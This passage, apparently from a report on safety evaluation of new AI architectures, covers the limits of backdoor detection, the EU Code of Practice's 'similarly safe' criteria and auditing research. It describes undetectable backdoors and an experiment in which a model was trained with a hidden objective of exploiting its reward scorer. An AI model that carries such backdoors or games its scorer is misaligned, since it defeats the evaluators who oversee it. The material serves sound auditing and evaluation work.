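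Most modern networks learn all their layers, so the second result doesn't apply to them directly. But it does rule out a general guarantee that inspection with full access will find every backdoor. The practical defence is for the evaluator to retrain the network with a random seed they choose, so that a dishonest trainer can't control the random numbers. Someone still has to check the layout for architectural backdoors. If a verification tool could complete a formal proof that no small change to a given input alters the answer, that would also rule out a trigger of that size for that input.

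### Whether old safety evidence applies to a new architecture

A developer that replaces the architecture of a well-tested model can reuse some of the safety evidence. If the developer removed dangerous material from the training data and trains the new model on the same data, the material is still absent. Test questions and scoring programs also remain usable, but the old scores don't, because they were measured on a different trained network. A probe that detects deception from the old model's activations has to be retrained, because the new model will represent the same information differently.

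Equal benchmark scores are weak evidence of equal behaviour. Mamba, for example, had low perplexity but failed in phone-book tests by Jelassi and colleagues. The same weakness could affect safety, because developers often place instructions such as "never reveal customer data" at the start of a long conversation, and a model with a fixed-size memory may lose them. A transformer's good record on short conversations doesn't show whether such a model will keep following its instructions in long ones. An evaluator can test this by putting a rule at the beginning, adding more and more text, and checking how often the model still follows it.

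European regulation has a procedure for this kind of comparison. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. It allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk if three conditions hold:

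1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. There are no known differences, including in "relevant architectural details", that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

The reference model must itself have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The developer must also know enough about its architecture, abilities and safeguards. (The web copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* leaves architectural details out of the third condition, so developers should work from the official PDF.)

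A model with a new architecture can therefore still qualify, but matching benchmark scores aren't enough. The third condition is weak because it depends on known differences, and little is known about a newly discovered design. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring a wide safety margin for missing information and measurement error. Before claiming similarity for a searched architecture, a cautious developer would check at least its memory, its hidden loops and how well existing monitoring tools work on it.

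Developers normally have to involve independent external evaluators, but the Code exempts models classified as similarly safe or safer, both from this requirement and from six-monthly updates to the safety report. External evaluators should get access to internal values, gradients and written reasoning "as appropriate", along with relevant training data and past results. This is close to what Casper and colleagues asked for, though "as appropriate" leaves room for dispute. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, which could be too short if evaluators first have to adapt their tools to an unfamiliar design.

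The Code also requires developers to describe the architecture in their safety report and explain how it differs from their other models. They must mention novel architectures that materially improve efficiency or capability. The Code's examples of relevant changes include written reasoning that has become harder for people to read. Developers must keep a full description available to regulators for at least ten years.

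These rules apply to few models. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chapter's chairs said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. The AI Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, but a more efficient architecture can reach the same capability with fewer. With a compute-equivalent gain of 3, like Primer's, a model trained with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations would fall below the threshold but perform like an ordinary model trained with $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is above it. The chairs have asked the Commission to consider criteria other than computation, including capability.

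### Substitute, guide or little help

Researchers disagree about how much inspection can contribute, and the most hopeful think it could replace much of testing. Casper and colleagues argue that tests can only reveal failures, while a thorough understanding of a network's computation could provide evidence that a kind of failure doesn't exist. Formal verification already provides such evidence for narrow properties, but nobody has an explanation of a large language model's general behaviour that is complete enough to replace tests.

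Sceptics expect inspection to help little with large networks. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as checking inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in claiming it. The sceptics' better arguments, discussed above, are that circuits have been found only for simple tasks, that the worst cases are exponential, and that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test.

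The best-supported view is that inspection helps evaluators decide which tests to run. They can use a gradient to find an input on which they expect the network to fail, then run the network to check. They can use the router counts and the layout to choose other tests in the same way. If an explanation is wrong, the test will usually show this with little effort, so evaluators don't need to understand the whole network.

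A 2025 experiment gives this view some direct support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, using interpretability tools, hostile prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment used a single transformer with a planted fault, and the training data may have helped the teams more than the weights did. Researchers could measure how much of the advantage depends on tools built for transformers by planting the same fault in a transformer and in a searched architecture, then giving separate teams equal time with each.
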